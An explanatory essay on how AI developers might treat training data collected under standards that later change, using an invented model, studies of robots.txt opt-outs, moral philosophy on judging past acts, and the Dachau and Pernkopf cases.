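# Building AI systems that tolerate later changes in society's moral judgments about their inputs

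## How the rules about training data change after a model is built

Modern AI models learn from material that people mostly made for other purposes, such as web pages, books, photographs, medical records and recorded speech. A model's inputs are this material and the labour of the people who cleaned and labelled it. Developers gather the inputs under the rules and expectations of the time, but people may use the finished model for many years afterwards. Meanwhile, a society's views can change about what developers may take, whose permission they need, and who deserves credit, meaning to be named or paid. Such a shift in what a society judges acceptable is a norm change. It leaves developers with legacy data, gathered under earlier standards, and with models already trained on it.

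Hospitals with old tissue samples and museums with old collections faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Trained models add a technical complication, because nobody can remove a piece of training data from a model the way a curator takes an object off a shelf.

### How a dataset becomes a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed recipe for using them to predict how a piece of text continues. Before training the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training software takes a small batch of text from the dataset, runs the model on it, and measures how badly the model predicted each next word or word fragment. Engineers call this measure the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss on that batch. The software moves all the weights a tiny step that way and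 goes on to the next batch. If $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, B_t)$$

where $\nabla L$, the gradient, is the list of slopes, one for each weight. A large model goes through a great many of these steps, and the finished weights are the random starting weights plus the sum of all the small moves.

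No part of a trained model's weights corresponds to a particular file, so there is no entry to look up and erase, even when the model can recite a passage word for word. During training, a single forum post slightly changes billions of weights, together with everything else in its batch. Each update also depends on the earlier ones, because the software computes the gradient at the current weights, $w_t$. Without the post, every later update would have been slightly different too.

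The dataset and the weights are also separate files, so deleting the post from the dataset changes the data for future training runs but does not change existing weights.

The two common ways to change a model by training are fine-tuning and retraining. In fine-tuning, developers start from the finished weights and run more training steps on a smaller dataset, usually to teach a task or a manner of answering. This adds new weight updates to those from the original training. In retraining, they go back to random weights and run the whole process again on a changed dataset. Retraining is the straightforward way to get a model that was never trained on a deleted file, and it costs roughly as much as the first run did.

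### An invented model with four sources

Suppose a company trained a language model called Larch in 2024 on data from four sources. The first is 40 million posts from a public web forum about home repair, whose terms of service let the owner license what users write. The second is 60,000 books, which the company bought second-hand and scanned, paying the authors nothing. The third is 200,000 letters about patients, which a clinic supplied with names removed. The patients had signed a form that allowed use "for research and to improve services". The fourth is 900 hours of oral history, which an archive recorded in a small fishing community in the 1970s, with a signed release from each speaker, and later put online.

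In this example, each of these arrangements met the accepted standards of 2024. Over the following years, the forum's users object to the use of their posts, and the public comes to condemn training on books without paying for them. Ethics committees decide that the clinic's wording was too vague to count as consent to AI training. The fishing community's elected council claims authority over the recordings, whatever the individual speakers signed.

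Each of these disputes resembles real ones. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and describe a "reluctant data contributor", someone whose data feeds AI systems they have no direct contract with. They cite moderators who made over 8,000 sections of the discussion site Reddit private, in what the paper describes as a protest against the company's new data dealings with AI firms. *FicSim* (2025), which introduces a dataset of fan fiction, reports that fan-fiction writers were dismayed to learn that some of their work was in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The *FicSim* team asked each author individually for a signature and offered a way to withdraw later.

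People often agreed to share their data before the technology that now uses it existed. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) examines the case of a start-up that wants the images users have uploaded to several platforms. Those users had accepted the platforms' terms, but they could not have foreseen a technology that makes new content out of what they posted. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which looks after the long-term design of the internet, similarly observes that most publishers of online information never envisaged its use for AI training.

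### Five kinds of value change

Philosophers of technology have studied how values change after a technology is designed, using wind turbines and cars as examples. The taxonomy used here goes back to *Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018). *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) sets it out with examples from engineering, and defines values as beliefs about what is good or desirable, such as safety or privacy. It criticizes designers because they tend to choose the relevant values at the start of a project and then treat them as settled.

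| Kind of change | Engineering example from van der Weij and colleagues | Example from Larch |
|---|---|---|
| A new value | Sustainability became a core aim of energy technology | Archives and developers accept that a community, and not only each speaker, has authority over recordings of its life |
| New relevance | Studies of noise made health a consideration in the design of wind turbines | Consent, which medicine has long required, starts to matter for public forum posts |
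| New priority | Car designers shifted weight from protecting occupants towards protecting cyclists and pedestrians | Paying authors comes to outweigh giving developers cheap access to text |
| New meaning | Privacy, once mainly about rooms and physical space, came to be mainly about information | Privacy in a clinic letter comes to include a say over its use, where taking out the names used to be enough |
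| New specification | The EU outlawed battery cages, so animal welfare now requires different housing | Valid consent comes to require a form that mentions AI training |

These kinds of change can overlap. Van der Weij and colleagues say that the car example could count as a new specification of "safety" if one describes the value more abstractly. The clinic appears twice in the table for the same reason, and a real dispute over its letters would probably involve both kinds of change.

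Different kinds of change still call for different responses. If only the requirements for consent have changed, the clinic can send its patients a better form and resume using the letters of those who agree. A new value may give a say to a party nobody had thought to ask, such as the fishing community's council, and better forms for individual speakers will not satisfy the council. The value may also be new only to the archive, since the community may already have held it when the recording was made.

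Van der Weij and colleagues trace changes in values to new information, new experiences and new moral problems. Their example of a new experience is Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera. People felt watched by a wearer across the dinner table even when the device recorded nothing, which suggested that privacy was about more than data. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, treat values as tools for evaluating things, which people carry over from earlier experience. This fits Larch's forum fairly well, because its users formed their idea of a "public" post when the readers were other people and search engines. That idea gave them little guidance about a machine that learns to answer repair questions in their place.

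Moral change can also permit new practices. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) gives the example of the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working and so preserve organs that doctors would once have lost. Nobody had previously needed to decide whether keeping a body alive for donation was permissible. Most ethicists concluded that it was, preferably with prior consent, and medicine adopted a new definition of death in the process.

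Training data could follow a similar path. Patients might come to see the use of their letters as an ordinary contribution to medicine. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a large audit of the websites behind AI training data, notes that some people already argue that machines, like humans, have a right to read and learn from the open web. If opinion relaxed, a company that had destroyed its only copy of the recordings when opinion was strictest could not use them again.

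### Changes in law, old breaches and conflicts

Law and norms influence each other, and they moved together in the battery cage example in the table, but they can also change separately. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) summarises the European position. A 2019 directive lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. Member states have written the reservation rule into national law differently. Poland requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while the Slovak text sets no requirement of form. A plain-language notice on a web page may therefore carry different legal weight in the two countries even if the public feels the same about it in both. Much of the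 law is also undecided. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 in a case about the assembly of an image dataset for AI training, and had not ruled by October. Its ruling will settle what German law requires, regardless of how public opinion has changed.

A newly discovered breach is a different case, because the standards themselves haven't changed. Suppose someone finds that Larch's books came from a pirate library and that the purchase receipts were forged. The company broke standards it already had. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol on consent and payment, cites a real example. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented that the AI search firm Perplexity was using undeclared identities and rotating its network sources to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Critics could appeal to an expectation that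 was already in place. A developer can respond to a norm change by saying that it followed the standards of the time, but it can't defend a breach that way.

Finally, values can conflict without any of them changing. Longpre and colleagues found that websites trying to shut out commercial AI companies often also shut out academic researchers and non-profit archives. Creators' control and open research both mattered before and after the restrictions, but the sites could not fully serve both. Such a conflict counts as norm change only when a society starts to settle it differently, which is the "new priority" in the table.

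### How anyone knows that a norm has changed

The obvious method is to ask people, but a survey of private opinion can give the opposite answer from a count of what people do. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between first-order normative beliefs, which are what a person thinks is right, and second-order beliefs, which are what that person thinks other people think is right. Second-order beliefs can govern behaviour even when hardly anyone privately agrees with them. In what Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, each member of a group follows a norm because they believe everyone else follows and approves of it, and they expect a penalty for deviating. Van de Poel repeats her example of female genital cutting, which remains widespread in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso although surveys there find low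 personal support for it.

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among members of the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour. Among academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against it and 31% in favour. Most of these practitioners therefore disapproved of something their field does routinely. That looks like pluralistic ignorance, although commercial pressure or powerlessness inside a large company would explain it equally well.

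The survey is limited by its sample, which after filtering had 212 public respondents and 76 practitioners, whom the researchers recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site. More importantly, all the answers date from 2025, so they cannot show whether attitudes changed over time. *FicSim* cites a 2023 Authors Guild poll in which 96% of authors opposed AI training on their work without explicit consent. That was a year before Larch's imaginary training run. The norm may have already changed by 2023, or authors may always have been opposed but not been asked until then. In the second case, it is generous to assume that Larch's books met the standards of 2024.

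To tell these apart, researchers would want to ask a random sample the same question every year. The World Values Survey is one general instrument, and van der Weij and colleagues also mention ValueMonitor, which traces values in a stream of texts even where the texts do not name them. But large surveys tend to ask about broad values, which may change slowly. Van de Poel reports a well-known estimate that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to shift unless something extreme happens, and another view that they change mainly as generations replace each other, though he adds that some studies find faster change. If the slow estimates are roughly right, a swing in attitudes to training data within two or three years is more likely to come from an old value becoming relevant to something new than from a change in deep values.

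### What opt-out signals measure

Websites provide much more evidence. A site can publish a small text file, robots.txt, to ask particular crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) to stay away from some or all of its pages. OpenAI's crawler for training data is called GPTBot, and Common Crawl's is called CCBot. Crawlers can ignore the request, but in a test on purpose-built websites, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited uninvited obeyed it. Because the files are public and web archives keep old copies, researchers can track how they change from month to month.

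The audit by Longpre and colleagues was the first to measure these changes on a large scale. They collected monthly snapshots, from January 2016 to April 2024, of about 14,000 web domains underlying three popular training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in those datasets came from sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers they tracked. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest and best-maintained sites it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The rise directly followed the announcement of crawler names such as GPTBot, which site owners could then block. Longpre and colleagues expressly declined to say that the earlier absence of restrictions had implied consent, so the rise does not necessarily show society withdrawing consent it had once given.

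Researchers had cautiously forecast that restrictions would keep rising, but Liu and colleagues, who followed popular sites until October 2024, found that the trend levelled off and partly reversed among the very largest. They counted 484 sites that removed their explicit restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, and a publisher can sell permission without changing its moral views. Another 79 sites expressly allowed GPTBot, including shops that probably wanted traffic and outlets for political misinformation.

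The most thorough study so far, Lawenda's from November 2026, examines who writes these signals. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl, reaching 3,445,751 sites. For each site, Lawenda recorded any signal that could express an opt-out from AI training and checked whether the site's file matched the templates of known website platforms or files on other sites. This distinguished settings that a platform switches on for its customers, settings that customers must switch on themselves, files shared between several sites, and files unique to one site. To check the lists, Lawenda also drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the complete Slovak registry.

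Opt-outs were rare, ranging from 0.70% of the listed German sites to 3.82% of the Czech ones. Most of those on the Czech and Slovak lists came from the default template of Shoptet, a platform for running online shops. The template allows search engines and disallows AI training, and it accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84% and the Slovak 0.88%. Archived copies of 25 shops show that this setting appeared on 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software release. A researcher comparing Czech websites in July and October would have found that opt-outs had increased about fourfold, although hardly any shopkeepers had considered the question.

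Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for cases where an intermediary sets the opt-out signal on its users' behalf. On platforms that made opting out the default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on.

The figure of about three quarters describes the two lists, not the whole Czech or Slovak web. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so a site that blocks CCBot rarely gets onto a list made from Common Crawl's data, and people who deliberately refused are under-represented. In the random Slovak sample, 4.30% of sites opted out. Platform defaults made up only 30% of those opt-outs, and files unique to one site made up 47%, though automatic generators produced some of those unique files.

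An opt-out often doesn't reflect a deliberate decision, and the lack of one is even weaker evidence of a decision. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups in October 2026 and found that 82% named no AI crawler and only 3.2% blocked one that collects training data. The researchers have a commercial interest, since they sell measurements of how visible firms are in AI answers, but the numbers are unsurprising because start-ups want people to find their websites.

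Artists have quite different interests, and many of them are silent too. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, most of that group said they would probably use it, even though 77% of the group doubted that AI companies would respect it. The hosting company Squarespace lets customers turn away AI crawlers with a simple switch, but only 17% of the 293 artists' sites that Liu and colleagues found there had it on. It would be a serious mistake to treat the other 83% as having consented.

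Lawenda found the same switch on at 0.19% of live Squarespace sites in the five countries, compared with that 17%. The two samples differ in date and place, but a gap of that size suggests that people with a direct stake in the question act on it more often, at least where acting takes a deliberate click. An opt-out that someone had to choose is better evidence of a judgment than one that came with the shop by default. An answer to a direct question, like the one Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains since July 2025, would be better still.

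Even when a site's owners deliberately block a crawler, they may not be objecting on moral grounds. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 on how many pages each company's crawler took for every visitor it sent back. The figure was about 14 for Google's search crawler, 1,700 for OpenAI's and 73,000 for Anthropic's. Owners who depend on advertising have enough reason to block the last two, whatever they think about consent. According to *terms.txt*, GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often disallow and also the one they most often explicitly allow.

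The robots.txt file would also express the judgment of the website's administrator, who may not own the content. Longpre and colleagues call administrators "imperfect proxies" for the copyright holders, especially on forums and social media. Standards bodies have adapted by using the newer term "AI preferences", which, according to Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), covers the wishes of anyone who holds content, whether or not they own the rights. On Larch's forum, the owner writes the file and might block GPTBot to sell the posts to another developer, or keep allowing crawlers while the users protest.

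The last weakness is timing, which is the most serious one for a finished model. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) observes that opting out has no effect once a model has been trained on a work. If Larch's forum adds a block in 2027, crawlers that obey it will stay away from then on. But the model was trained on the posts in 2024, and a line in robots.txt can't express what the people who wrote them want done about that.

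## Judging past collection by present standards

Suppose it is 2030, and ethics committees now agree that the clinic's old form did not amount to consent to AI training. A newspaper columnist writes that Larch should never have had the patients' letters. Readers could take this as a verdict on what the clinic and the company did in 2024, on the people who did it, on the model's use in 2030, or on whether the patients deserve some remedy. People arguing about legacy data often shift from one of these questions to another.

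### Four questions about one collection

It helps to ask separately:

1. Was it wrong to collect the material?
2. Were the collectors to blame?
3. May anyone hold and use the material now?
4. Who owes what to whom?

Whether the collection was wrong, who is to blame, whether the data or model may be used now, and what is owed are separate questions. The clinic may have wronged its patients with a vague form, yet its staff deserve no blame if every ethics committee in 2024 accepted such wording. Collecting the forum posts may have been fine, but running the model could stop being acceptable once most of the forum's visitors have switched to it. If the scanned books came from a pirate library, the company was wrong to take them and is to blame, but it may use a book if the author later sells it a licence, though approval given afterwards has its own difficulties. A small firm that built a repair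 app on Larch, knowing nothing about the data, has done no wrong but may still owe something to the people whose work it profits from.

Proof that the company followed every rule in force in 2024 may clear its staff, but whether the company may keep running the model is a separate question, which that proof doesn't settle.

### The argument against continued use

The strongest case for changing an existing model does not accuse anyone in the past. It runs as follows:

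1. Using the material today is a present act.
2. People should judge present acts by the best moral standards now available.
3. By those standards, it is wrong to use material that someone obtained in this way.
4. So the users should stop, or make good what they are doing.

The company might deny that it is using the letters, since the training software read them in 2024 and in 2030 the company only runs the weights. But running a model, selling access to it and paying to store a dataset are all things people do in the present and could stop doing. Whether running the weights counts as using the letters is harder to settle, because it depends on whether a model carries forward a wrong in its data. Nobody has this doubt about a physical collection, because a surgeon who opens an old atlas is clearly using it.

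One objection to the second premise is that present standards may be wrong too. People in 2024 also believed they were acting on the best standards available, and people in 2060 will probably find fault with those of 2030. But someone deciding in 2030 has no better standards to use. Similarly, doctors know that later research will overturn some of today's treatments, but they don't return to the treatments of 1990 for that reason. The objection does support caution about irreversible steps.

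The third premise is the weakest, because it moves from collecting to using. A rule against taking letters without consent covers only the taking, and people live without guilt in cities with walls built by forced labourers. A critic therefore needs a reason why the use itself wrongs somebody. A patient may have a continuing claim over her letter, so that each new use without her agreement wrongs her again. Use may also reward the collectors and encourage imitators, or the user may be keeping a benefit that should have gone to someone else. The continuing claim is a strong reason in the clinic's case, since the letters are still private, but a weaker one for a forum post about a leaking tap.

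Even if all three premises hold, there may be a good enough reason to keep using the model. If pharmacists relied on Larch to catch dangerous drug combinations and had no substitute, switching it off would harm people who had no part in the dispute. The conclusion therefore allows users to make amends instead of stopping, for example by paying, telling people where the material came from, or restricting what the model does.

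### The case for the standards of the time

Defenders of the company also have a serious case, starting with fair notice. Nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet. Legal systems generally refuse to punish people under criminal laws passed after the act, partly for this reason and partly because a government that could criminalize past acts could make anyone guilty. If a developer asked in 2024 what consent the letters required, got an honest answer and followed it, the developer did everything anyone could reasonably expect.

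People also need stable rules in order to plan. The company spent money on Larch, other firms built products on it, and clinics may have reorganised their work around it, all because the arrangement looked settled. If any later swing of opinion can undo such plans, it becomes risky to build anything on other people's data, including the medical research most people want. According to the journal introduction *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the philosopher Daniel Loewe makes a similar argument about land, holding that the legitimate expectations of today's citizens outweigh old claims to get territory back.

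An expectation deserves less weight if its holder had reason to doubt it. The Authors Guild's poll found near-unanimous opposition among authors in 2023, so a company that scanned their books in 2024 could rely on industry custom but was taking a risk it could see.

The last part of the case concerns blame. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that people should pass judgment on remote societies, a view he called the relativism of distance. As Fricker (2010) explains in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, an outlook is a "real option" for a group if its members could live by it in their own circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves. The life of a medieval samurai or a Bronze Age chief is not a real option for anyone now, so on Williams's view it is inappropriate to call those ways of life right or wrong. He made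 an exception for justice, and held that all societies existing today are close enough to judge one another.

Fricker objects that the test draws the line in the wrong place. A group of Western liberals could not sincerely adopt the outlook of a Yemeni village or of the Victorians, yet Williams wanted to allow judgments about both. She also sees no reason why being able to adopt an outlook should decide whether one may criticise it. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by interpreting his idea of an outlook differently. The dispute hardly affects AI, because Williams allowed judgments about the recent past, and the moral outlook of 2024 will not be as foreign to people in 2030 as a samurai's is to us.

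Fricker's own proposal is narrower and more useful here. She describes a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys, without sadism or self-deception, because nearly everyone thought it part of good discipline. In her view, he acted badly because he was assaulting children, but blaming him is inappropriate because his place in history kept him from seeing it that way. She limits this excuse to ignorance with a "structural" cause, meaning a historical or cultural one. A teacher today who doesn't see that caning is wrong, when everyone around him does, is still blameworthy, even if his childhood beatings explain his failure to see it. A schoolmaster of the earlier period who recognised that caning was brutal and carried on is also blameworthy, although fear of losing his job might reduce the blame, perhaps to nothing.

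That last schoolmaster resembles the many AI practitioners who told Loakman and Lin that they disapproved of their field's practice. Anyone who held that view in 2024 and scanned the books anyway can cite pressure at work as an excuse, but not the ignorance of their time. The archivists who recorded the fishing community in the 1970s have a better excuse if hardly anyone in their profession had thought that a community might have authority over its members' recordings. Fricker suggests responding to such people with "moral-epistemic disappointment", which means criticizing what they failed to see without blaming them for it.

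Fair notice and the limits on blame are good reasons not to punish the people who built Larch, and its users' reliance on it is a reason to give them time to adjust. But these reasons don't show that the company may keep using the letters indefinitely. By 2030 it has had notice of the new standard, so if it ignores that standard in later plans, it does so knowingly.

### When circumstances overtake an injustice

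The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that something unjust when it began can later become just. In an example from *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), several groups live on a plain, each with its own waterhole, and there is enough water for all. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole, which is plainly unjust. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole. F's members now have nowhere else to drink, so justice requires G to share with them. In Waldron's term, circumstances have "superseded" the injustice.

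Waldron insists that the drought changes what people have a right to, not just which remedy is practical. Once F is entitled to drink there, there is no continuing injustice to remedy. Whether F owes G compensation for the original invasion is a separate question. In another version of the case, F could have reached other water if it had stayed at home, but the invasion left its members stranded, and their small children would die on the long walk west. He argues that G must still share with the children, who did nothing wrong, even though the injustice created their need.

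The example is based on a real case in New Zealand. The British Crown bought most of the South Island, about 34 million acres, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for a little over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron accepts an official tribunal's finding that this was unconscionable. But the country's population has grown about twentyfold since 1840, with much intermarriage, and farming and cities have transformed the land. He concludes that justice now cannot mean handing everything back as if nothing had happened, though apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due.

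This reasoning would help Larch only if something like the drought happened. For example, if rural patients came to depend on the model for medical advice they couldn't get elsewhere, they might have a claim to its continued operation, however the company obtained the letters. The cost of retraining is not a comparable change in circumstances, and neither is the passage of time, which Waldron says has no effect by itself.

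One objection is that this rewards wrongdoers who hold out long enough. A developer could take what it wants, make itself indispensable, and wait. Waldron answers that people should not commit injustices, that others should stop them if they do, and that recent injustices should be reversed at once. He adds that the prospect of supersession is no reason for delay, and may even make the injustice worse by adding to the victims' despair. But he refuses to deny people justice later in order to deter others, which he compares to hanging an innocent man. This is consistent, but it protects victims only if somebody acts before the wrongdoer becomes indispensable.

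*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* separates two claims that victims might make: restitution, which is getting back the thing itself, and reparation, which is making up for the wrong. Changed circumstances can defeat the claim to restitution, but the claim to reparation survives. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) also defends redress against Waldron's thesis. Waldron treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question, so he disagrees with these critics less than it seems. On all of these views, a company could be allowed to keep running its model and still owe the patients something.

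### Duties that come from benefiting

Other people may also owe something, including some who did nothing wrong. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos. B, C and D work five hours a day and grow 200 each. D then secretly diverts the underground river to boost her own harvest, but mistakenly dries out her land and C's. B, who knew nothing about the diversion, harvests 400 kilos. D kills herself, and C will starve unless A or B gives her 200 kilos.

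The political philosopher David Miller listed four connections that can make someone responsible for helping: having caused the harm, being morally at fault for it, being able to help, and belonging to the same community. On the island only ability to help applies, which suggests that A should help C, since A has the most to spare. Butt finds this hard to accept, because B's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C. He therefore adds benefiting from an injustice, even involuntarily, as a fifth connection that may create a duty.

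Butt extends the claim to victims who are not destitute. He argues that an injustice distorts the fair distribution of goods, and that the distortion remains as long as an innocent third party keeps the gain. An old common-law principle counts against this view, holding that losses should lie where they fall unless there is a good reason to shift them. Butt points out that the law already makes people return some innocent gains, such as mistaken payments, though it rarely does so for benefits in kind. *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* criticises arguments of this type for neglecting cases where it is implausible that the beneficiary should have to pay, and seeks a criterion for identifying them.

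In the Larch example, the firm with the repair app is in B's position. The company that trained the model is not, because it chose to take the data and is responsible for its own acts. The island case is also unusually simple, since B gains the same 200 kilos of root that C loses. Butt uses "victims" to mean people whom an injustice has harmed as well as wronged. An author whose book was used to train Larch may have sold as many copies as before, so her loss would be the licence fee she might have received, which is much harder to establish than a failed harvest.

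Butt's argument also depends on an initial injustice. If the clinic's form met every standard of 2024 and opinion changed afterwards, it is not obvious that any injustice occurred.

### Three readings of a norm change

Moral realists hold, as van de Poel explains, that values exist independently of what anyone thinks. On their view, caning was always assault and the public eventually found that out, and the patients may likewise have suffered an injustice in 2024 that nobody noticed until later. If the new view of consent is a similar discovery, the clinic wronged its patients whatever its staff believed, and Butt's duties can fall on everyone who profits. But a society may move away from the moral truth as well as towards it, and realists find it hard to explain how anyone could tell which had happened, because no instrument detects values. The best test available is probably whether the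 new view holds up against better information and the objections of the people it affects.

A norm may also change because the world has changed. Copying repair tips from a forum did little harm when the copiers were hobbyists. Once a machine can absorb all the tips and draw away the visitors, copying them violates the old principle that one should not ruin what one takes from. Waldron's waterholes are an example of the same kind of change. On this reading, the collecting was acceptable and the company owes nothing for it, but the company has to reconsider its use of the posts from the time circumstances changed. Mistakes in the new norm are also easier to find, because it has no basis if the forum's visitors never left or left for another reason. If circumstances change back, using the posts may become acceptable again.

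Or people may simply feel differently now. Van de Poel describes desire-based accounts, on which values come down to what people want, so new wants mean new values. On such an account, the collectors did nothing wrong and owe no repair. The company may still have to respect the new attitude, because consent exists largely to give people a say over their own affairs. A patient who now wants her letter out of use need not prove that she has discovered a moral truth. On the simplest desire-based account, a norm cannot be mistaken, even if it is short-lived. More refined accounts look at what people would want if they were fully informed. On these, an objection could be mistaken if patients held it only because they wrongly thought the company's staff were reading their letters.

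Van de Poel sees promise in treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people may justifiably revise when they gain new information or experience. This view suits training data well, because hardly anyone in 2024 had much experience of what models would do with such data. He says a change in values can be judged as progress, regress, neutral or uncertain, and for a technology this new, "uncertain" will often be the honest verdict.

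When it is unclear whether a new norm is right, there is a good case for quarantine, which means taking material out of use but keeping it under restriction. The company stops a use that may be wrong, and can reverse the decision without having lost anything irreplaceable if the norm turns out to be mistaken. But people lose the use of the material in the meantime, and quarantine does not satisfy anyone who objects to the company holding the material at all.

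### The Dachau hypothermia data

People in this debate most often cite two cases from Nazi medicine. Both are far worse than anything in the Larch example, but they show how scientists, publishers and religious authorities decided whether to use material when nobody defended how doctors had obtained it.

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp forced prisoners into tanks of ice water and recorded how they cooled and which methods rewarmed the survivors. The German air force wanted to save airmen who came down in cold seas. Dozens of prisoners died. American prosecutors presented the experiments as crimes at the Nuremberg Doctors' Trial of 1946–47, so condemning them did not require a later change in norms. *From scientific exploitation to individual memorialization* (Czech, 2021) observes that the camp experiments visibly influenced rules on human research from the immediate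 postwar period.

Opinion about the results took much longer to settle. The American army doctor Leo Alexander wrote up the findings in 1945, and hypothermia researchers cited them for decades. When the physiologist Robert Pozos wanted to publish the data in the late 1980s, Arnold Relman, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to print them. In 1990 the same journal published a review of the records by the surgeon Robert Berger. He found that the experiments lacked an orderly protocol and that the records contained contradictory figures and signs of fabrication. He concluded that scientists should reject the data on scientific grounds alone.

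If Berger is right, nobody had to choose between respecting the victims and saving lives, because doctors couldn't safely use these numbers to treat patients. No authority ruled for the whole field, and editors and researchers made their own decisions. The case suggests checking how useful the material is before weighing its usefulness against the wrong done in collecting it. It doesn't settle whether using good data from such experiments would be permissible.

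### The Pernkopf atlas and the Vienna Protocol

The Pernkopf atlas is a harder case because many surgeons think its drawings are excellent. Eduard Pernkopf, an anatomist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, became dean of the University of Vienna's medical faculty in 1938 and rector of the university in 1943. The first volume of his atlas appeared in 1937. According to the Medical University of Vienna's *Elsevier donates original drawings of the Pernkopf Anatomy Atlas* (2021), the anatomical institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people, including many members of the resistance. An expert commission concluded in 1998 that victims of the Nazi courts had most likely served as models for the drawings.

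Anatomists had dissected the bodies of executed people for centuries, but that custom is a poor excuse when the state is executing people for their politics. Pernkopf can hardly claim structural ignorance, since he shared responsibility for driving hundreds of Jewish scientists and students out of the university. A student who learned anatomy from his book in 1970, knowing nothing of its origin, deserves no blame. The history only began to come out in the 1980s.

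The publisher stopped printing and licensing Pernkopf's atlas in 1994, and Elsevier, which acquired the rights in 2003, upheld that decision because of how the atlas was made. Thousands of copies remained in use. *Body of evidence* recounts that in 1997 the University of Vienna sent libraries a one-page letter about Pernkopf's Nazi connections and the possible victims, and left each library to decide whether and how people should use the book. One medical library moved its copies from circulation to its history collection.

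In 2016 the American nerve surgeon Susan Mackinnon, who kept the atlas open during operations, asked the publisher for permission to reproduce a painting. She and her colleague Andrew Yee also put the ethical question to Joseph Polak, a rabbinical judge in Boston who had survived the Bergen-Belsen camp as a child. His answer is part of the Vienna Protocol, which appears in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains* (Polak, 2017).

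Polak starts from a rule of Jewish law that nobody may derive benefit from the dead. That rule would normally forbid using the drawings, and the rules against photographing the dead and gazing at them might too. But the duty to save a life, *pikuach nefesh*, overrides such prohibitions. Polak concludes that most authorities would certainly permit a surgeon to use the atlas to help save lives, and that some would permit it for teaching medicine. He adds the condition that anyone who uses the atlas must make known exactly what the drawings are, which gives the dead at least some of the dignity they are entitled to. He bases this condition on a ruling by Isser Yehuda Untermann, a former chief rabbi of Israel, about sacks of earth containing the remains of Jewish martyrs. Untermann called for a separate grave with a large monument explaining what lay there.

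Polak accepts most of the argument against continued use. The rule against benefiting from the dead applies to the use itself, so he does not need to explain how guilt passes from Pernkopf to a surgeon in St. Louis. He then allows an exception when a stronger duty overrides the rule, but requires the user to make amends by telling the truth.

The exception depends on whether surgeons need the atlas, and they disagree about that. In a survey of nerve surgeons, 13% said they were using it, and 69% were comfortable using it once they knew its history. Staff at the Medical University of Vienna accept its use as a last resort for a patient but want to keep all other use to a minimum. They train students and surgeons on about 1,000 donated bodies a year. They worry that continued use of the atlas suggests great science can come from ignoring ethics. They also noticed that a picture the atlas's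 admirers chose to show its superiority depicts a very rare nerve arrangement.

In 2019 Elsevier agreed to give the university the surviving original paintings and €30,000 to digitise and catalogue them. The contract allows historical research with proper context but rules out commercial use in anatomy textbooks. The public can also learn how Pernkopf's institute made the paintings.

Human remains raise the additional question of burial. *The history of the Vienna Protocol* (Hildebrandt, 2025) explains that the protocol also responded to remains discovered between 2014 and 2017. In 2014, workers replacing a water pipe in Berlin found bones near a former institute that had received specimens from Auschwitz. The authorities cremated the bones before anyone had properly investigated the connection, and Jewish law forbids cremation. The expert recommendations published with Polak's protocol therefore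 call for securing the remains and records first, then trying to identify the victims and contact their families, and only then deciding on a resting place.

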